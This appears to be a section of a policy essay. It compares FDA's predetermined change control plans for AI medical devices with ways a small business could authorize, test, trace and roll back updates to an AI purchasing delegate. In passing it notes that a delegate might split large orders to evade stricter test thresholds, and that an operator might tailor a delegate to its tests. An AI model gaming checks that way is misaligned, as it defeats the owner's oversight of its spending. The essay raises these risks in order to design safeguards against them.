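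The authorization should also expire. FDA's guidance sets no expiry date for a PCCP, but research on bio-creep supports having one. Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full expert review "every couple of years", with automatic approval in between. A delegate probably needs a shorter period, because its model may change nine times a year and its market changes too. One year, or a smaller number of accepted updates, would be a reasonable starting point.

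When the authorization expires, the delegate could keep working with its current version for a few weeks, but no new version could take over until the owner renewed her consent. Freezing the delegate for much longer would be risky, since a model that never changes can also get worse at its job. With five delegates, she would have only five reviews a year, so she could spend an afternoon on each. She could read some of the year's contracts and compare the prices with published ones, which might reveal losses that didn't show up in the practice negotiations.

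Renewal also risks bio-creep. If she makes the current version the new reference every year, and each is 5 points worse than the one it replaces, she will lose 25 points in five years even if she reviews every change carefully. She should keep the first version's results and judge the total change since then. She may still accept a lower score, perhaps because the market has become harder, but she would do so knowing the total loss.

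## Who approves, who controls the model and who enforces

A PCCP works partly because the company that changes the device needs FDA's permission to sell it. The bakery owner has no such power over the company that changes her delegate's model. She can write careful criteria for new versions, but somebody has to run the tests, keep failed versions out of her negotiations and take responsibility for the loss if one is used anyway. Device law assigns each of these jobs to someone, but for a delegate they depend on contracts that few companies wrote with this purpose in mind.

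### The manufacturer, FDA and the users

The manufacturer trains the model, writes the plan, runs the tests and judges the results. Federal rules require it to do this under a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The manufacturer must review and approve each design change and keep a record of it. FDA regards compliance with these rules as essential to a PCCP because it doesn't see the evidence for an update before release. FDA must refuse a plan submitted with a PMA application if the manufacturer's methods, facilities or controls violate the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, FDA can withhold clearance on those grounds only if there is a substantial likelihood that the violation could seriously endanger health.

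FDA's authorization letter identifies the plan by title and version number, so the maker and any later inspector can compare an update with the same fixed text.

Hospitals and their patients do not approve updates beforehand. They rely on FDA's review of the PCCP and on FDA's power to act if the maker ignores it. FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labeling that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. A hospital that dislikes an update can stop using the device.

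### Departing from the plan, and changing it

FDA considers it a deviation if the maker doesn't or can't follow its plan. The agency's examples include failures in data management or retraining, and results that miss the performance criteria. If an updated version fails a test, the maker still follows its plan by recording the failure and keeping the old version on the market, but deviates from it by releasing the failed version.

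A deviation from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". Here these terms mean, roughly, that the maker is selling a version without the authorization or notification that the law requires, even if the device isn't contaminated and its label isn't false. Federal law prohibits putting such a device into interstate commerce, and possible consequences include seizure and a court order to stop. The maker does not have to use its plan, and may skip a listed change or ask FDA to authorize it separately.

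These penalties are serious, but FDA has to discover the deviation first, and it may do so only through an inspection, a complaint or the manufacturer's next submission. The scheme therefore relies heavily on manufacturers deciding that a deviation isn't worth the risk.

A maker that wants to relax a criterion in its plan or add another change generally needs a new marketing submission, because FDA expects most alterations to a plan to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA asks for a summary of the differences and, where feasible, a copy with tracked changes, and it focuses its review on what is new. Some makers of 510(k) devices can use a "special" 510(k) if well-established methods exist for evaluating the alteration. Under either type of submission, a maker that rewrites its test after a disappointing result has to show FDA the new wording.

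### Who does these jobs for a delegate

At least two companies usually stand between the bakery and its delegate's behavior: the model provider and the operator, the firm that builds the delegate on top of the model and sells the service. Set beside the device scheme, the jobs fall like this:

| Job | Medical device with a PCCP | The bakery's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Manufacturer | Model provider |
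| Changing the prompt and tools | Manufacturer | Operator |
| Testing the new version | Manufacturer, under a quality system | Nobody has a duty to test it for the bakery's purposes |
| Approving the conditions for updates | FDA | Owner |
| Acting against a breach | FDA and the courts | Owner, under her contract with the operator |
| Bearing the harm from a bad update | Mostly patients | Owner |

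The owner approves updates, as FDA does, but has almost none of its powers. She can't inspect the model or the provider's records, and the only penalty she can impose without going to court is to switch providers. Her advantage is that she knows what she wants and may refuse an update for any reason, whereas FDA has to judge what is safe and effective for other people.

A person who uses an AI delegate normally has a contract with the operator, which has its own contract with the model provider. If the provider replaces the model without warning, the operator may be as surprised as the user. The operator can promise the user a stable model only if the provider has made the operator the same promise, or if the operator is willing to pay for the consequences of a change itself.

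### What providers may change, and with how much notice

A firm that builds on a provider's model usually names the model in each request. Providers commonly offer a dated name for one fixed version and a general name for whichever version they currently prefer. A firm that uses the dated name keeps the same version until the provider retires it. If it uses the general name, it receives updates automatically and may not notice them.

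Using a fixed version solves much of the problem, but the model's behavior can still change. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its models had made some of Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks, although it hadn't updated the models. An operator using a fixed version could still have sent the bakery worse answers.

Retirement is the harder problem because the owner can no longer refuse an update and keep the old model. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that year before withdrawing the GPT-4.5 preview. Providers have good reasons to retire models, since each one takes up computing capacity and old ones may have weaknesses that newer ones lack. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released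 models for as long as the company exists, but has not promised to let customers keep using them. If it gave an independent tester access to the preserved models, the tester could still compare a new version with the one the owner first approved.

Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough time to test one replacement, but not a second if the first fails. Suppose the operator needs two weeks for practice negotiations and four for a live trial, and the owner takes a week to decide. If the new model fails, 11 days remain to find another, which would also need seven weeks of testing and review. The operator can gain time by testing each new model when it comes out, without waiting for the provider to announce the old one's retirement.

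People who use a provider's own app have had less protection. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and restored it for paying users only after complaints. OpenAI's terms promised individual users 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would materially harm them, but this promise didn't cover changes to the model. Users who disagreed with the new terms had to stop using the service. Under device law, by contrast, the company making the changes needs someone else's agreement to alter the plan.

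The same terms limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 of a $6,000 loss caused by an update. Providers revise their terms often and large customers negotiate their own, but a small business will seldom get terms much better than the standard contract.

### Who could test on the owner's behalf

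The operator is the obvious candidate because it already has the transcripts and the practice mills, can test a new model once for all its customers, and wants to keep those customers. But it may save a lot of money by moving to a cheaper model, and it would be judging its own decision. Device law tolerates a similar conflict of interest because a manufacturer that cheats risks seizure of its product. An operator risks little beyond complaints, and the owner may never notice that her prices have become worse.

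An independent assessor would help with this if enough customers shared the cost. Suppose one thorough test costs $20,000 and the model changes nine times a year. No bakery would pay $180,000 a year, but 2,000 customers could split it for $90 each. They would share most of the tests, and each could add a few of its own, such as one for the bakery's rule about relying on a single mill.

An assessor that the operator chooses and pays has a reason to please the operator. FDA raises this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Innolitics reports that the experts who score a device's answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, even if the "expert" is a language model. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is also considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data or carry out parts of the assessment.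 By the independence standard, a judge built by the company that made a delegate's model shouldn't score that delegate's transcripts.

An insurer that covered delegates' mistakes would want good tests because it would pay for the failures, but it would care only about losses under the policy. If the policy covered only breaches of the mandate, the insurer would care whether the delegate paid more than $520 a ton, but not whether it paid $510 when it could have paid $480.

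A regulator could require operators to disclose which model is in use and how they tested it, or set standards for assessors. No agency now reviews updates to purchasing delegates the way FDA reviews a PCCP, and approving the conditions of every small business, such as a bakery, would be far too expensive. The case for a regulator is stronger where consumers use delegates for small purchases, since few of them would read test results or have enough at stake to pay for testing.

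For the bakery, the most practical arrangement is probably for the operator to run the tests and an assessor to check a sample of the results. The assessor would also hold some practice cases the operator has never seen. This costs less than fully independent testing and makes it harder for the operator to tailor its delegate to the tests.

### Medical devices built on another company's model

A company that builds a medical device on someone else's general-purpose model is in much the same position as the delegate's operator, so FDA's discussion paper (docket FDA-2026-N-7874) covers the closest real case. The paper distinguishes changes that the device maker starts, such as its own retraining, from a model's ongoing evolution and from updates by an outside developer. According to Hall Render, the outside model may affect what the device refuses to do, how it formats its output and how the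 maker controls versions, while the maker may know little about the model's training or evaluation.

Two of the paper's 26 questions concern who approves changes and who controls the model. Question 22 covers which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system, and Question 24 covers how a maker should deal with changes to an outside company's model.

FDA's tentative approach uses the results of a device's premarket tests as a baseline. After a change to the model, prompt or guardrails, the maker would retest the same capabilities and compare the results with that baseline. A PCCP might authorize some of these changes in advance. The method suits a delegate well because it tests the finished product and works the same way no matter who made the change.

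A device maker can test an update before release only if it knows the update is coming and can hold it back. FDA wrote its existing guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for makers that control the release of their own updates. If an outside developer replaced the model without warning, patients would use the new version before the maker had tested it. The maker would be unable to follow its plan, which is a deviation under the wording of the guidance. The device might then be adulterated and misbranded because of something another company did. It is unclear whether FDA would enforce the rule this strictly, and Question 24 suggests that the agency is still looking for an answer.

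That risk gives device makers a strong reason to secure control before they sell anything. Hall Render advises them to review their contracts and technical controls for versioning, update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, urges them to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes. It also describes repeating the same performance test every night to detect unannounced changes, an idea it put to FDA in October 2024. A nightly test would probably catch a large change within a day, but patients could use the altered device in the meantime. A change in behavior that the test doesn't cover could go unnoticed for much longer.

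FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit Foundation Model Device Master Files, which would be confidential. A file could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures and results for different patient groups, and could include commitments to announce updates. A device maker could rely on a file without seeing its contents, but the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

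A purchasing delegate could use something similar, with an assessor holding the file in place of FDA. The commitment to announce updates would help the bakery more than details of the architecture, because the operator would know when to start testing. Getting developers to take part would be difficult. FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by Innolitics, and asks in Question 25 what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer may not bother if medicine is a small market for it. Flour purchasing is an even smaller one, though developers might respond if operators in many kinds of business asked for the same commitments.

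### How people answered FDA

FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Groups representing health care providers wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument applies at least as well to the bakery owner, who knows less about models than a hospital does. It doesn't settle how to divide responsibility when one technology company trains the model and another sells the product. The model developer knows more about what changed, but the seller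 knows what customers use the product for, and only the seller can test for those uses.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's members include device makers, model providers and health systems. In its comment of October 19, 2026, the Chamber accepts FDA's idea of rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it warns that unclear boundaries could lead to very different burdens for similar devices, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing the risk. Rules for delegates could create the same incentive. If an operator had to test its delegate strictly only for orders above $500, the operator would have a reason to let the delegate split a large order into small ones.

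The Chamber also wants industry and standards bodies to help FDA write the evaluation standards. Companies know a great deal about how their products fail, and a test that ignores this knowledge may be useless. But they also have an interest in tests that their current products pass. A principal should probably welcome the companies' expertise but still want somebody else to choose the pass mark and keep the test cases.

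CTA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in an earlier letter to forcing generative AI into rules designed for physical devices, arguing that such rules could hinder rapid safety updates. This is a drawback of any approval scheme, because a delegate with a known security flaw shouldn't keep negotiating for seven weeks while its replacement is tested. The owner could allow an urgent fix immediately and lower the delegate's spending limit until the tests are complete.

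Much of the disagreement is about timing. In Question 18, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this exchange, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of the model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that FDA will agree to it. She points out that FDA's guidance already allows a similar exchange for other devices, but says the agency has been reluctant to make it in her firm's experience. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority.

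Whether monitoring can replace testing for a delegate depends on how much damage a mistake could do. Monitoring is enough for a bakery's weekly sugar order, because the owner can notice a bad price and correct it the following week. It is a poor substitute for testing when a single message can commit the bakery to buying a year's supply of flour.

FDA hasn't resolved any of this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that FDA says the discussion paper doesn't address whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing powers, and that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's work. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials were still discussing how to adapt their rules to generative AI at a conference in October.

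### What an owner can do without controlling the model

The owner's best chance of enforcing an advance authorization is to make the operator responsible for it. The operator would promise to use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, pass on retirement notices promptly, and keep any new version out of her negotiations until it passes the agreed tests. The operator would also need her agreement to change those tests. A small bakery can't usually negotiate such terms, but it can choose an operator whose standard contract includes them.

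She would also need a remedy if the operator broke its promise. Ordinary damages would be hard to claim because she would have to prove what the old version would have paid for the same flour. A payment agreed in advance would avoid this problem. If the operator owed her 3% of the value of any contract that an unapproved version signed, she would receive $3,000 on a $100,000 flour contract. US courts generally enforce such payments only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty. An operator with 2,000 customers on similar terms could owe $6 million after one unannounced update, so it would have a strong reason to demand a fixed version and proper notice from the provider. It has far more bargaining power with the provider than any of its customers do.

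A payment from the operator wouldn't release the owner from the flour contract. Under the ordinary law of agency, a contract can bind a business that gave the other side reason to believe its representative had authority, even if the business had privately limited that authority. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to a delegate whose model has changed, but the owner shouldn't expect to escape a bad deal by telling the mill she never approved the new version.

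It is therefore safer to stop an unapproved version before it commits her to anything. The operator could attach the model's version name to every order and contract, and the bakery's purchasing software could hold back any from a version not on her list. This would give her a small part of FDA's power to keep a product off the market. The check depends on the provider and the operator labeling versions honestly, and it won't catch a change that keeps the old name. A regular test like the one Innolitics describes could catch some of those changes.

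An operator could also build the delegate on an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run. With its own copy, the operator would decide when to change the model, and no provider could withdraw it. The operator would then be in nearly the same position as a traditional device manufacturer, and most of the PCCP's structure would apply. However, the owner might get a weaker negotiator, and she would rely on the operator to fix security problems that a provider would otherwise handle.

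If no operator offers a fixed version or a way to block unapproved updates, the owner can't enforce an advance authorization, however well she writes it. She could still let the delegate collect quotes, compare them and draft offers, but sign the flour contract herself. For small routine purchases, she might reasonably give blanket consent to updates and set a spending limit low enough that a bad update can't do much harm.

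## Announcing an update, watching it and undoing it

An update that has passed its tests can still do harm if users don't know about it, or if nobody notices that it works worse in practice. The last component of a Modification Protocol, the update procedures, addresses these risks. The law requires some of these steps and FDA may impose others, but several important ones appear only as questions in an appendix to the guidance.

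### What a device maker must do and what FDA only asks about

The maker first explains how the new software will reach its users. FDA asks whether the update will install itself, perhaps while nobody is using the device, or be installed by hospital staff. For reusable equipment, it also asks how the maker will check afterwards that critical safety features such as alarms still work. The plan should explain how the update will affect people who already use the device.

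The maker then revises the labeling, which includes the instructions for use. FDA recommends that the labeling describe the changes, the data behind them, the device's current performance and how users will learn of further changes, for example through a version history. The labeling should cover only changes in the user's version. If it describes a change that the maker hasn't made, FDA may consider the device misbranded. If the device must carry a unique device identifier, a new version or model also needs a new code to distinguish it from earlier ones.

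After release, FDA expects the maker to monitor safety and performance. Federal rules separately require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In the appendix, FDA also asks how the maker will track harm from each update, spot a decline in one group of patients, and count wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. A maker with no plan to monitor performance in real use should explain why it doesn't need one.

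Section 515C (U.S. Code § 360e–4) lets FDA require notice if a device "does not function as intended" under its plan. The section doesn't specify who must be notified or how quickly. FDA's only question about returning to the previous version is whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for doing so.

| Step | Status for devices |
|---|---|
| Adequate directions for use, and labeling that is not false or misleading | Required by law |
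| New identifier for a new version or model | Required by law for devices that must carry one |
| Labeling needed for safe use as the device changes | FDA may require it in the plan |
| Notice if the device does not work as planned | FDA may require it in the plan |
| Telling users what changed | FDA recommends it |
| Monitoring performance in use | FDA expects it |
| Letting users read the labeling before an update, or opt out | FDA asks the maker to consider it |
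| Criteria for returning to the previous version | FDA asks the maker to consider it |

Even the questions have some force, because FDA can ask for more information before it authorizes a plan.

### Installing an update between negotiations

No law sets update procedures for delegates, so the owner and the operator would have to agree on them. Installing an update while the device is idle is the easiest of FDA's ideas to copy. The bakery's model changed overnight between two messages to the mill. The operator could instead finish each negotiation on the version that started it and use the new version only for new purchases. This won't always work, because the provider may withdraw the old model before a long negotiation ends. An urgent security fix also can't wait, so in that case the operator should tell the owner and hold back any commitment until she has looked at it.

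FDA's question about alarms also has an equivalent for AI delegates. After each update, the operator could place a dummy order at $521 a ton to check that the purchasing software blocks it, and trigger a request for approval to check that it reaches the owner's phone. These checks take minutes and test the software around the model, which a change to the prompt or tools can break.

FDA also asks whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and report clinically important differences. An operator could similarly run the new version on the situations in which the old one accepted a contract, and tell the owner which contracts the new version would have asked her about first. She might then discover a bad clause in time to cancel.

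### What to tell the owner, and when silence is enough

Release notes for a general-purpose model tend to describe the model, while the owner needs to know what will change for her bakery. A useful notice might read as follows, with invented figures:

> From March 9, your delegate will use model B instead of model A for new purchases. Item 3 of your authorization allows this change. In practice negotiations, B captured 79% of the available gain, compared with 80% for A and 81% for the first version you approved. B asked for approval in 97% of the cases you marked, and A in 96%. B agrees to split deliveries more often than A does. Negotiations already under way will finish on A. You can stay on A for new purchases until its provider withdraws it on June 30, if you tell us by March 6.

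The notice lists what got worse, because a list of improvements alone would give the person the delegate acts for no reason to object. It also compares the update with the first approved version, to guard against bio-creep, in which small declines that are each acceptable add up over successive updates.

Under US contract law, silence usually doesn't count as acceptance, but two parties can agree beforehand that it will. The owner could agree that a new version takes over unless she objects within seven days. She has already consented to that kind of change and to the test, so her silence means only that she isn't using her veto, and it shouldn't extend the authorization. If the update is a new model generation that she left off her list, or if it failed a test, it should take over only if she approves it.

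Silence is also a poor basis for consent if she never saw the notice, so the seven days should start when she opens it. She must also have a real alternative. If the old version disappears the day the new one arrives, she can opt out only by switching models or doing the work herself. Her silence could be enough to let the new version place small orders, but when the stakes are higher, as with a contract for a year's flour, she should confirm explicitly before it signs.

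People tend to ignore notices, so sending one adds little to blanket consent, and most of the protection has to come from the tests. Sending fewer notices would help. With about 43 updates a year across five delegates, the operator could send separate notices only for changes that make something worse or affect when the delegate asks for approval, and put the rest in a monthly summary.

If customers can opt out of an update, the operator has to support and monitor the old version as well as the new one. A reasonable compromise is to let customers who decline stay on the old version until a stated date.

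### Tracing a contract to a model version

Suppose the owner finds a minimum volume in a contract that she would never have accepted. She needs to know which version agreed to it and whether she had authorized that version. FDA asks device makers how users will see version information when they review the device's outputs. For a delegate, a version name on each contract is a start, but the operator should also keep a log with these details for each message:

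- the time, and the exact model name that the provider's system returned with the answer
- the versions of the prompt, the tools and any software that checks the delegate's actions
- the notes on past deals that the delegate could read
- the mandate and advance authorization in force, and the test report that qualified the version
- any approval from the owner
- the number of any resulting order, contract or payment

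The log has to record the model version for each message because one negotiation may involve two versions. The model name returned with the answer is more reliable than the one the operator requested, which may be a general name that doesn't identify the version.

The device rules that FDA cites in its December 2024 guidance require makers to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release. For a flour contract, keeping records for four years would be sensible, because that is the usual US time limit for suing over a sale of goods. The owner should have her own copy, since the operator may owe her money if the log shows that an unapproved version signed the contract.

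A log can show which version acted, but often not why. Once the provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it again, and even a model that is still available may answer the same question differently the second time.

### What agent payment specifications record

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement of the donation to April 28, 2026.

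In AP2, a mandate is a signed digital record. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs "open" mandates, which set conditions such as permitted sellers, a price range or a total budget. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that transaction. The seller and the payment companies then check the closed mandates against the user's conditions.

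Neither the mandates nor the receipts have a field for the model version. The mandates do carry a version number, but in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* it refers to the record's format. AP2's *A2A extension*, as of January 2026, has agents declare their roles, such as shopper or merchant, but not a version. AP2 leaves the identification of trusted agents to the surrounding commerce protocol, so a version could appear there.

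AP2 also has no rule for what happens to a mandate when the model changes. An open mandate identifies the agent by a cryptographic key. If the operator replaces the model and keeps the key, the mandate stays valid and the seller sees no difference. A user can authorize twelve monthly payments with one mandate, so if the operator releases a new model every six weeks, eight or nine versions might spend money under the same mandate.

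The omission makes sense because AP2 relies on ordinary software to check each purchase, whichever model proposed it. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The checks can enforce a price limit, but they can't ensure that the agent negotiates a good price within it. AP2 also covers only checkouts and payments, so it may not apply when a delegate agrees by email to buy a year's supply of flour and pay later.

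Operators could add version control themselves by giving each model version its own key. An open mandate would then work only for the version the owner signed it for, and a new version would need a new signature. AP2 also lets developers define new conditions, which could include a list of permitted versions. Sellers' software must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed, which is safe but would block most purchases until many sellers had adopted the new condition.

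AP2 doesn't record the model version, but the log can partly make up for this. Each AP2 receipt contains a short code computed from the closed mandate. If the operator stores that code in the log next to the model version, the owner can trace a payment to a version.

Short mandates help as well. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. A model is unlikely to change in an hour, but negotiating a flour contract takes longer. If an open mandate has to last longer, the operator could stop using it at each update and ask the owner to sign a new one.

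The rules may still change. The FIDO Alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications, and its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, could add a version field.

### Deciding when to go back

Before the new version starts work, the owner should set the conditions for returning to the old one. Otherwise, an operator that has just moved to a cheaper model will be tempted to wait for more data after a bad month.

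One clear breach of the mandate, such as committing to a single mill without asking, should be enough to suspend the new version. Judging prices takes more orders because they vary from one order to the next. Suppose the price the bakery pays, relative to the published price, has a standard deviation of $15 a ton. After seven orders with each version, a new version that was exactly as good as the old one would look at least $5 a ton worse about 27% of the time. If she went back to the old version whenever she saw such a gap, she would reject many good updates.

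A clean record is also weak evidence at this scale, because thirty orders without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of nearly 10%. The operator sees far more orders. If 2,000 customers each place ten a month, a mistake that happens once in a thousand orders will turn up about 20 times in the first month.

The operator could therefore release the new version to 100 customers first. They would place 1,000 orders in a month, so there is about a 63% chance that this mistake would occur at least once before the other 1,900 customers get the update. The operator should tell the bakery owner if she is one of the first 100, and she could reasonably ask for a lower fee.

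If the new version meets a condition for going back to the previous one, the operator should promptly tell every customer who used the new version and list the contracts it signed for them. This notice would be equivalent to the one FDA may require for devices. The operator may be reluctant to send it because it invites claims for compensation, so the operator's contract with customers should set a deadline.

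### Contracts outlast the version that signed them

When a device maker restores an earlier version, the error stops affecting new patients, though patients who were already misdiagnosed may have been harmed. A delegate's mistake can keep costing money after the operator has replaced the model. If the replaced version agreed to buy 300 tons of flour for a bakery, the bakery will probably still have to pay for it.

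Unfinished negotiations don't return to their earlier state either. If the new version told the mill that the bakery's current supplier had cancelled, the mill still knows. The restored version also has to honor any promises the new one made, so the operator must keep the full record of offers and commitments. But if the delegate's own notes on how to bargain contain bad habits from the new version, the operator should replace them with the copy from before the update.

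The old version may also be impossible to restore because the provider has withdrawn it. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the delegate signs anything.

The live trial of small orders is the most useful precaution, but it needs a limit on the total as well as on each order, because a delegate can place many orders. AP2 lets a user set a maximum for each payment and a total budget. With limits of $500 per payment and $3,000 in total, a bad version could spend at most $3,000 before the owner reviewed its results. The operator would need a separate limit on promises to pay later, because AP2's budget doesn't count them until a payment takes place.

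The owner could also have the delegate ask for the right to cancel within a few days. If the mill charged an extra $1 a ton for this right, it would add $200 to a 200-ton contract. That may be worth paying on the first large contract a new version negotiates, but probably not on every contract.

If something goes wrong, the operator should first pause all new commitments. The delegate could still collect quotes, but not make or accept binding offers. The operator also has to withdraw the delegate's outstanding offers, because the mill could accept one during the pause, and should stop any open payment mandates. AP2 recommends giving users a way to manage these mandates but sets out no procedure for telling sellers that a user has cancelled one.

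The pause can't last long. The bakery uses 200 tons of flour a year, or nearly 4 tons a week. If it has two weeks' supply in storage and no other deliveries due, it needs another way to buy flour well before that runs out.

The authorization should therefore name a fallback, much as Fibresolve keeps version 1 for patients whose records lack the newer inputs. The last accepted version is usually the best choice while it is available. After that, the operator could use a model from another provider that has passed the same tests, since both providers are unlikely to withdraw their models at once. The operator would have to retest this model whenever the prompt or tools changed, or it might fail when the bakery needed it.

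The final fallback is for a person to take over. AP2 already allows for this, because a seller can decline the automated approval and have the user approve the exact purchase. The owner could phone a mill and buy enough flour for two weeks, even at a slightly worse price. She would need a current list of open offers, deliveries and deadlines, which the operator should send her as soon as it pauses the delegate.

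## Where advance approval of changes has been used, and with what results

The safeguards suggested for the bakery borrow heavily from FDA's scheme. Few makers of AI devices use that scheme, and there are no public data on whether updates made under a plan cause more or less harm than other updates. Insurers and drug companies have worked under similar schemes for longer, but there is little evidence on their results either.

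### How many AI devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues searched FDA's databases for a 2026 research letter in JAMA Health Forum. As Eglovitch reports, they identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. They also checked what the public record of each plan disclosed:

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
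| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

FDA reviews the full plan, but the public sees only a summary, so details missing from the public record may still be in the plan. A hospital choosing between two devices, however, has only the summaries.

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions for use, 33% notices in the software's interface, 30% direct messages to users and 18% release notes. Fifty-five percent used at least two methods. The most common method is also the easiest to miss, since a radiologist who has used a program for a year has little reason to reread its instructions. Similarly, an owner who relied on an updated help page to learn about changes to her delegate could easily miss them.

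The share of devices with a plan is uncertain. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read FDA's summaries for 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 and found PCCPs for 28 of them, or 16.7%. If both counts were right and covered the same devices, only 15 of the other 626 devices, from 2023 and 2025, would have had a plan, which is hard to believe.

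Dabek and colleagues probably missed some plans. They date the first one to the third quarter of 2023, but FDA had authorized Caption Health's heart-imaging software with a plan on February 24 of that year. The date comes from *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), the Federal Register order that later added this type of device to the regulations. More recently, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found that 12 of 86 AI authorizations (14%) in the second quarter of 2026 referred to a PCCP. One of the 12 had received its plan in an earlier clearance. On any of these counts, more than four in five AI devices have no plan.

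In the Caption Health order, FDA also turned some of its recommendations into binding rules, though only for one type of device. According to the order, a planned change may make the software's output inaccurate, or users may misunderstand the change and misuse the device. Any maker of this type of software must therefore document its planned changes and how it will test them, and assess their risks. The labeling must state that the device has a PCCP, describe the changes already made and include a version history.

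### Why most makers do without one

The most common explanation is that a plan may not save time. In *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, a late 2024 Medtech Insight article, the lawyer Joshua Oyster said many companies were waiting to see whether plans would prove useful. FDA encourages makers to discuss a plan with the agency before they apply, and he wondered whether this extra step would cancel out the time saved. He also noted that FDA asks for a "limited number" of changes without giving a figure, so the limit might depend on the reviewer. Companies also had few public examples to learn from.

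Regulators accept part of this criticism. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the international document on these plans, acknowledges that a plan adds preparation time and initial costs, and may delay a product's launch. It suggests that a maker worried about delay could leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with its first change.

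Figures from Innolitics strengthen the argument about time. In the second quarter of 2026, FDA took a median of 170.5 days to decide on a Traditional 510(k) but only 29 days on a Special 510(k), the shorter form for certain changes to a maker's own device. Makers used 12 Specials that quarter, for changes as substantial as a new version of a mammography model and the extension of a brain-imaging program to adolescents. A company that expects one or two such changes may reasonably prefer to wait a month each time rather than spend several months on a plan. The two medians cover different products, though, and not every retrained model qualifies for the shorter form.

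Makers may also retrain their models too seldom to need a plan. The earlier finding that fewer than 2% of authorized AI devices had reports of retraining supports this, but makers could be retraining so seldom because they find updates too troublesome to file.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are still unsure how to manage changing models under FDA's expectations. That is plausible, but they infer it from the low number of plans and didn't ask manufacturers. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which counts against the idea that only experts can get one. They concluded that "unidentified barriers" remain. A survey of manufacturers that considered a plan and decided against it would probably be more informative than another count of authorizations.

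Oyster compared PCCPs with an older FDA shortcut that lets accredited outside organizations review some 510(k) applications. The shortcut's share of applications fell from a peak of 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020, partly, it seems, because FDA often had to redo poor reviews. A PCCP doesn't depend on outside reviewers, so it won't necessarily fail for the same reason, but the comparison shows that companies may make little use of a faster route even after Congress creates one.

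Device makers' low use of PCCPs is only weak evidence against advance authorization for delegates. Writing a plan costs about the same whether a maker uses it once or nine times. If the bakery's model changes every six weeks, the owner and her operator would use the authorization far more often than most device makers use a PCCP, and they could share the cost of writing it with other customers.

### What happened after the updates

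No public figures show how many makers have released a change under their plan. FDA's online record for each 510(k) shows whether the agency authorized a PCCP, but doesn't list the changes made under it. Someone could try to compile a list by comparing old and new versions of the labeling. The Fibresolve update is a rare published case, but the study of it measured accuracy on stored scans and did not track patient outcomes.

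There are no data on recalls or injuries after such updates either. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices that FDA had cleared by March 2024. Eleven of them (7%) had causes related to a change, compared with 5% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. Seven of the 11 involved changes to software, and the others involved labeling, suppliers or manufacturing processes. The companies were still investigating another 37 recalls, so the real share may be higher. The study doesn't separate devices with a PCCP from those without, and few devices had one by then.

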